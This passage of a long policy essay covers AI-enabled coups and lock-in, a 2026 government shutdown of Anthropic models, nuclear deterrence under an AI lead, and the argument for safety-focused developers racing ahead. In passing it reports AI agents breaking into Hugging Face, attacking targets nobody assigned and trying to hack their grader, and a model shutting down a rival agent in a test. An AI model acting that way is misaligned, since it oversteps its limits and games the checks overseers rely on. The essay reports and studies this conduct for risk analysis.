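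Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April 2026 shows how access to advanced AI can narrow, though access was still far from exclusive. Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. According to Mondaq, the company let only a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and the US government test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Davidson and his co-authors had recommended sharing hacking abilities in roughly this order and had warned that safety concerns would concentrate access, and both happened with Mythos. Anthropic did not keep the model to itself, since the partners included competitors such as Google, but a private company had decided which organisations could protect themselves first.

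Anthropic did not keep that power for long. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that when Anthropic wanted to admit more companies to Glasswing, the White House refused and Anthropic complied. He doubted that the White House had the legal authority to decide this.

The government went much further in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the sequence of events. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework for companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, the publicly available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees.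 The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the demonstration had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. The company restored access to Fable on 1 July, but only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

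Insurance Journal (2026) called this the most significant intrusion ever by officials into an AI company's operations. It is good evidence that an AI company cannot simply ignore the state, since a company worth more than $900 billion withdrew its best products within hours of receiving a letter. However, the company still depended on customers, employees and courts. In the scenarios that worry Davidson and his co-authors, executives conceal what their AI can do until the government can no longer stop them.

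The same events are less reassuring about heads of state. In early June a Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for AI models without a plausible legal basis. The administration used export law instead, and the shutdown ended in a private agreement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters about sales to particular customers, but had never used one so broadly. A Harvard Law Review essay found the export rules a strained fit. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

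More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders objected in an open letter, disputing that the capability was unique to Fable. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, previously Trump's adviser on AI, publicly warned against restricting access to the best American models. Congress asked questions, and the shutdown lasted only nineteen days, but the government kept much of its new influence. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by mid-July the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request.

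Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the review framework was still unpublished in October. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but distinguishes a process with published thresholds and deadlines from one that depends on officials' discretion. This distinction is useful for judging coup risk because outsiders can tell when a leader abuses published rules, but have much more trouble when nobody knows the criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes this complaint about the June order, saying it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

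The order shows that the executive can decide quickly, and with little outside review, who may use the most capable AI. A president who wanted exclusive access would need that power, though he would also need much more. In this case, the order took AI away from people without giving the president an AI that only he could use, and nobody used the models to attack Congress or the courts.

### Why such rule might not end

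Past dictatorships have not lasted as long as their founders hoped. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of totalitarian states mainly to war, resistance and failed succession. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or have just been unlucky so far.

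Caplan thought that totalitarian rule survives only if each leader hands power to another believer, which often fails to happen. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy. Caplan blamed the outside world for much of the difficulty. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he argued that as long as free countries exist, totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to them, and those leaders may lose faith when they see how much better other people live. A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours and face no foreign army, and its dissidents would have nowhere to flee. Caplan considered whether technology might solve the remaining problems, for example by prolonging a ruler's life or revealing which possible successors were loyal.

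AGI might solve them more completely. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make some institutions capable of lasting for millions of years. They call a feature of the future locked in if it was uncertain before some moment and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Permanent rule by one group and human extinction are both examples. Their argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but it does not rely on superintelligence.

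The argument begins with how an institution could preserve its goals. Later generations may disagree about what the founders meant by a written constitution. With AGI, an institution could store an entire artificial mind that understands the founders' goals and ask for its judgement on situations they never imagined. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, so the stored mind need not change over millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it against accidents.

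The institution would also need to act on those goals faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI could do all the work the institution needs to survive. The AI systems might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restart them from their original state, or have several copies with different experiences vote on difficult decisions. A very conservative institution could forbid research that might lead its AI to question the original goals, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

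Finally, the institution must stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his co-authors assume it starts with uncontested economic and military dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and it could watch people closely enough to prevent them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Citizens might otherwise live much as they liked. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could probably last until it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

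This argument covers only what would be feasible, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a precise set of goals, as the authors acknowledge. The argument also assumes uncontested dominance, which would be even harder to achieve. A dictator who had taken over one country would still have foreign rivals, possibly with nuclear weapons, and his subjects could still compare their lives with those of people abroad. He would therefore face Caplan's dilemma until he had defeated or isolated the rest of the world.

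Succession might also be harder to abolish than it seems. When the ruler died, his AI would have to obey either an heir or some record of his wishes. An heir could change course, as Deng did. A record would avoid that risk, but the ruler could no longer change his own mind unless he made an exception for himself. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution whose goals they could not later revise. They add that stability might arise without such a decision, for instance if people stopped dying of old age and no new technologies remained to disturb the existing order.

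Estimates of the danger differ widely. In 2008, long before today's AI, Caplan gave a 5% chance on Econlib that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation it called highly simplified. The two estimates may not describe the same event, and both rest only on informed judgement. Lasting rule over the whole world requires more to go wrong than a coup in one country does, so it is reasonable to put its chance well below Davidson's 10%.

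### Whether permanent rule would be a catastrophe

Many researchers count lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe alongside human extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies. The argument depends on the tyranny being permanent, because people have been able to recover from terrible governments in the past and correct moral mistakes that almost everyone once shared. If a world ruler had permanently imposed the moral opinions of 1700, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Even a well-meaning ruler could do this kind of damage by being wrong about something important.

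Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important risk from AI, after a takeover by AI itself and ahead of bioterrorism. He told AXRP that few people want to kill everyone and powerful people have every reason to prevent it, whereas many people want more power and some of them will already control advanced AI. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might worry less about a coup in a weak country, because its dictator could not shape the whole world, but Davidson said it would still be a tragedy for the people living there.

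Some people think a single world power could be good if the right institutions controlled it. Bostrom's singleton might be a democratic republic, and it could prevent wars and arms races that separate states cannot stop by themselves. Finnveden and his co-authors observe that humane values and liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or ensure that people always made important decisions democratically.

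The same disagreement arises over whether a country should merge its AI companies into one national project. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a merger could reduce competitive pressure, allow more spending on safety and make theft harder. They oppose it unless necessary to reduce other risks, because everyone would depend on a single supplier that no outsider was competent to check. Davidson was somewhat more favourable in his interview. He said that AI companies are now under so few constraints that a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the current situation, but he still thought that several well-regulated projects would probably be safest.

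Caplan was much more suspicious of world government. He warned that turning to it for protection against global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. Supporters of a well-governed singleton can reply that it would have elections, courts and limits on its own power, but these protections would have to work for as long as the singleton lasted.

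## The view that a lead in AI would not give control of the world

A permanent world government, whether a dictatorship or a republic, would first have to overcome every state that refused to join. Many strategists doubt that the best AI would be enough to do this. They expect the leader's rivals to stay too close behind, and several of those rivals have nuclear weapons. Even a very good design for a new weapon is of little use until someone builds the weapon in large numbers.

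### How far ahead the leader would need to be

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that domination requires level 30 AI against a rival's level 15. If so, a country at level 29 would have little to fear from a leader at level 30, because its weapons, defences and planning would be almost as good.

Whether anyone could get fifteen levels ahead depends on how fast AI improves. If AI gains one level every two months, a leader who is six months ahead is only three levels ahead. But suppose that at level 20 AI becomes good enough at research to make progress five times faster, so that each new level takes about 12 days. When the leader reaches level 20, the follower is at 17. Over the next six months the leader climbs fifteen levels, to 35, while the follower climbs three at the old speed, to 20. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stays at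 fifteen levels.

People who agree about the size of today's leads can therefore disagree about whether those leads could bring domination, because they expect different amounts of acceleration. If progress only doubled in speed, six months would be worth six levels. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic would give about the same result, if levels rose in step with benchmark scores. A follower could also narrow the gap by copying. If it stole the leader's model and cut its delay to one month, it would be only two and a half levels behind, even at the faster pace. The levels are only an illustration, and nobody knows how many a leader would need to dominate.

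Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leads will become very large. Each addition of computing power and data brings less improvement than the last, so it may be harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They accept that better algorithms could change this, if each generation of AI found the next improvements quickly enough.

They add that an intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and with it any chance of domination. This gives a government good reason to doubt that it would benefit from an explosion. It is much less reassuring to the government's rivals, who would be in danger if the leader kept control and perhaps also if it lost control.

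### Why a weaker state can resist a stronger one

A country that got fifteen levels ahead might have a much larger economy and much better conventional forces than its rivals, but some of them could still destroy its cities. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to change this. He makes his case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

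Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A small country with a weak army was almost helpless unless it had a powerful ally. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. They still cannot make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

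Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a stronger state that only wants to expand.

The weaker state can bid only if it has second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let it retaliate. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single method of attack could destroy them all. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. None of this requires advanced AI. As a Lawfare article explains, the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology.

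However, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that better AI could help an army take territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The leader in AI might therefore dominate most of the world while a few nuclear powers stayed independent. This would fall short of what Bostrom meant by complete world domination, but it would still be bad for the countries that were dominated.

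To dominate the nuclear powers as well, the leader would have to undermine their second-strike capability. It could try to destroy their weapons before launch, shoot the missiles down in flight, or stop commanders from giving the order.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for them. But modern submarines are very quiet, and the ocean is vast and noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

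AI might find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources, such as underwater microphones, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the policy researcher Govind Pimpale imagines large constellations of radar satellites, backed up by satellites whose lasers can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine continuously. The radar satellites could also track missile trucks.

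The country that owns the submarines could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could reach them. On land, an army can cover its roads with netting, build dummy trucks, or drive the real ones faster. Many of these measures are cheap, and a country does not need good AI to use them.

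Both sides of this contest would take time to build what they need, and a country that adapts slowly can be vulnerable for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, this tracking was never good enough for the United States to disarm the Soviet Union.

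### Shooting missiles down

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path, tell real warheads from decoys, and hit targets moving at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a system under discussion in the United States might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

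Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. He compares what a defender must spend to stop a missile with what the attacker spends to add one. The defender loses if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, but would win if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile. He expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit and shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike.

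By Pimpale's figures, a tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, so the two sides would only be even. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $100,000. Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale examines two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from components, assembly and testing. He gives reasons to expect some of this. For example, one navigation device for satellites sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

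He also assumes that the rival's AI is too far behind to lower its costs. A rival three levels behind would probably get most of the same savings on its missiles. His argument therefore depends on a large gap, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider unlikely.

Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because there are other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Better surveillance might catch some of them, but the leading state could hardly be sure it had caught them all.

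### Cutting off the commanders

Hacking is the most uncertain of these threats, since outsiders know little about how well nuclear powers protect their networks. An attacker might disable early-warning systems or block the order to launch. Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling communications would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime.

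Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions for retaliating if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles if an attack appeared to have killed the leadership. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a warning system outright. He expects AI to help an attacker more by confusing or delaying the people who rely on the system while missiles from nearby submarines are in flight, which takes no more than about ten minutes.

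### How certain an attacker would have to be

An attacker could not rehearse any of this against the real target. It would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, silos and bombers almost simultaneously, using thousands of machines that had never done the job before. If the attack required a thousand independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be about 37%. Careful planners would build in backups, but they would have to estimate the reliability of the whole plan from simulations. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could make that estimate reliable, because it would lack the necessary information about the enemy. For example, if a general chooses his plan by tossing a coin in private, even a very clever opponent cannot predict his choice.

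Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, asked what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. Even if he did, acting on it would put American cities at risk of nuclear retaliation if the system were wrong.

The best reply to Fearon is that the leader might not need certainty. US policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying as many enemy weapons as possible, on the grounds that losing two cities is far less terrible than losing twenty. Most academic specialists reject this approach because even a few surviving weapons could do unbearable harm. But if AI allowed a country to expect five nuclear explosions on its territory instead of 300, its threats would be more believable. Pimpale also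 thinks the leader could gain enormous bargaining power without attacking. A country fighting for its existence might still accept more risk than the leader would, so this advantage would help most in disputes over less vital interests.

In the companion post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale treats the ability to disarm every other nuclear power without suffering unacceptable damage as a decisive strategic advantage in itself. That ability would remove the greatest obstacle to such an advantage, but the leader would still have to govern the countries it had disarmed.

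### From better ideas to more weapons

Factories, budgets and armies would also have to adapt to AI before it changed the balance of power. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use electricity as their main example to study what happens when armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and depends on many other inventions to achieve its full effect.

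Armies and navies used electricity in searchlights, telegraphs, gun controls and submarines. Together these uses changed war profoundly, though no single one transformed it. Electricity also made factories more productive, so countries could make more weapons of every kind. These changes took decades. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity had its full effect on manufacturing only in the 1920s, after factory owners had rearranged their buildings around electric motors and utilities had built central power stations.

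Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this work to argue that military power will continue to depend on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. They noted in 2025 that robotics was progressing relatively slowly, which would limit how quickly a leader in AI could manufacture these weapons. Fearon argues that although an AI might design an excellent drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small disputes about production, and train an army to use it. He suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best, and that this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

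AI might shorten these delays. If it made everything happen ten times faster, the half-century that electricity needed would become five years, and at a hundred times faster it would become six months. Pimpale adds that much of the cost of military hardware comes from office work, which AI could take over without better robots. The argument from mass production is weakest if the leader begins with sabotage by software, as IAPS suggested.

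Ding and Dafoe's research also gives a reason to doubt the sceptics. They argue that an army can use a general-purpose technology well only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry. They therefore disagree with scholars who expect such technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio signals in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from electrifying its forces as fully as Britain did. In 1930 Russia had only just reached Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person. If AI follows this pattern, a leader's advantage would arrive slowly but might last for decades. Rivals would have more time to respond than Aschenbrenner expected, but they could not count on catching up just by buying or copying the best model.

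### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the usefulness of comparing superintelligence with the atomic bomb, as experts and officials regularly do. For four years only the United States had the bomb, the most powerful weapon in the world. It also had by far the largest economy, yet it did not come close to ruling the world. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal, and Stalin did not lift the blockade for almost a year.

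One explanation is that American leaders did not want to use their advantage. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that these leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The United States also had less power than its monopoly on atomic bombs suggests. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, with roughly thirty aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of US officers studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The country had succeeded in developing the bomb but had not yet built enough weapons to win a war.

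American leaders may also have thought they had plenty of time, and a government that expects its lead to last has less reason to do something terrible before the lead ends. In 1948 US intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949.

These explanations are hard to separate because the United States was both reluctant and weak. Later events give some evidence that reluctance mattered. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, many times more than the Soviet Union, and it still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate, at least against America's allies.

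The monopoly therefore shows that a country can have a total lead in a revolutionary weapon without being able to dominate the world. It is weaker evidence about a lead in AI, because AI might also help a country produce the weapons it lacks, while a bomb could not help design better bombers or build more bombs.

### What the sceptics concede about a very large lead

None of these writers rules out that a lead in AI could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that very advanced AI would let its owner dominate rivals whose AI was no better than today's. They do not call any of their arguments conclusive.

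Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than nuclear powers can adapt. If it does, a leader might have a brief chance to attack before its rivals move their missiles or protect their networks. The rivals would see new satellites and interceptors long before the leader had enough of them, but they might never learn that an AI system had found their missile trucks in data the leader already had. Winter-Levy still expects politics and military bureaucracy to slow the leader down. Lalwani says a sudden jump in AI could change the calculation about deterrence, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

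Fearon concedes less, but he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He considers this fanciful, and thinks that nuclear weapons would then be a comparatively minor problem. He also allows that an AI able to disable all of an enemy's military communications while protecting its owner's could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while. But he objects to assuming that superintelligence could do anything physics allows, because no defence could then be adequate and there would be nothing useful to discuss.

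Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge the limits. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

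## The view that cautious developers must be at the front

People who fear that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else sometimes conclude that they should build it first. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that if one developer refused to build it, others who care less about safety or democracy would. In their view, a careful developer at the front could at least make its own systems safe, influence its rivals, and keep the best AI out of the hands of a would-be dictator.

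In the company version of this argument, a safety-focused developer should stay level with the leading companies or ahead of them. In the national version, the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. These aims can conflict. A law that slowed every American company equally would satisfy the company version, because no careless American rival could take advantage of it, but it would satisfy the national version only while China remained behind.

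### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Sam Altman made the company version of the argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. He thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, five years after DeepMind began, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges.

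Less than two years after OpenAI's founders set out to stop someone else from gaining too much power, they did not fully trust one another with it. In September 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", according to emails that came out in his later lawsuit against OpenAI. They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they were writing to object to Musk's own plans. He wanted control of a new for-profit company, and they thought this might let him become a dictator himself.

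They wanted a for-profit company because the research was becoming too expensive for a charity. Musk left the board in 2018. That December, he warned his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately to rival Google. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

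OpenAI, now almost eleven years old, is one of two companies that dominate the frontier, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it. The other frontier company is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because of their concerns about safety. The two compete fiercely.

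### Anthropic and the cost of staying level

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, as the Council on Foreign Relations has noted. He and several colleagues left because OpenAI's pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic started five years behind OpenAI and had no models, but its founders had built the OpenAI models it needed to match.

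By 2023 Anthropic, too, was telling investors that it had to move fast. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the company predicted that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is too early to test this, but a company that believed the prediction would have to reach the front by 2026 or give up.

Anthropic is now almost six years old and did reach the front. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September 2026 that it was winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. That position is expensive. Fortune, citing the company's November 2026 securities filing, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue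 at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic must therefore keep growing quickly to pay its bills, which makes a long pause much harder to afford.

### Safe Superintelligence and the attempt to avoid products

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the following month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as quoted by Amadori and colleagues. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built one, so that it would not have to rush its research to satisfy customers or improve quarterly results.

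SSI still needed investors, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, roughly one three-hundredth of what Anthropic has now committed to spend. Gross left for Meta a few months later. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might change its plan and release something earlier, because superintelligence was taking longer than expected or because people needed to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

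SSI is now two and a half years old and is not among the companies known to build the strongest systems. It keeps its research secret, so it could be further along than it looks, but there is no public evidence of this. Of the three late entrants, two reached the front by selling products and raising enormous sums. SSI tried to avoid selling products and has much less money. Three cases cannot prove that a laboratory must become a large business to compete, but anyone who plans to enter the race for the sake of safety should expect strong pressure to become one.

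The three histories also complicate the claim that AI is coming anyway. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Each new competitor then gave everyone else less reason to expect the race to stop.

### The race to the top

Anthropic answers that a careful competitor changes how the others behave. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible and give other companies reasons to adopt them. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

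In the best recent example, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Romero reports that Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. This is good evidence that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards, although a series of hacking incidents that summer had already put OpenAI under pressure to act.

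Practices that lose a developer customers may not spread so easily. In a reply to a critic that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block a lot of legitimate biology. Competitors have sometimes used this to attract customers by advertising their own models as more permissive.

In his reply, Amodei also gives a better argument for being ahead. Anthropic had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards. He estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. A company in second place would have fallen further behind if it had waited as long. A lead therefore gives a developer time to work on safety, if it is willing to give up some of the lead.

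But the developer has to move fast to get that lead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, when a company is not leading. This is a weaker claim than "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic. If a company can do useful safety work from second place, it has to weigh the extra influence it would gain by leading against how much it would speed up other developers.

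### Whether a company at the front stays careful

Calvin's wider complaint was that Anthropic increasingly behaves like the companies it meant to improve. He cited compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research with AI, and a new safety policy that dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not be confident enough that its systems were safe. Amodei replied that the deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown, and that the policy needed to be flexible. This does not fully answer Calvin, because speeding up AI is part of the ordinary business of a company at the front.

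In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

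His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but left the other steps to wait for coordination. Meanwhile, it kept accelerating. Amodei published the essay while METR was conducting the study that found Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast as before. The Indian Express (2026) reports that staff who used the company's best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These estimates are informal and probably too high, but they show how much a company would give up by slowing down alone.

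Amodei's plan did not require Anthropic to slow down alone, so he did not break a promise. But a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown and a company that only wants a good reputation would both keep going until the others agreed. The sacrifices Anthropic has made on its own, such as delaying Mythos, are therefore better evidence of its intentions than its proposals are. Karpf grants that competition between AI companies is dangerous but objects to letting its current winner, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, decide how the industry should regulate itself.

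A developer's good intentions might still not be enough to make its AI safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), one reason was how Mythos 5 behaved in extreme test conditions. In an experiment where several AI agents competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

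Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

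The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything. Even so, the conclusion is worrying for the company version of the argument. If Anthropic's models were safe mainly because of what they could not do, each more capable model would remove part of that protection, and Anthropic was building more capable models faster than before. A second METR assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

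Anthropic may still be more careful than its competitors. Semafor (2025) reported that Anthropic ranked first in two independent safety rankings, with a C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, considers Anthropic's culture much better than OpenAI's but still inadequate. He describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

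Supporters of the company version can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that Anthropic be better than whoever would replace it. This reply is strong if about as many dangerous systems would be built, about as soon, without Anthropic. It fails if even the best company's precautions are too weak to prevent a disaster and its success brings the disaster closer.

### The case for a democratic lead

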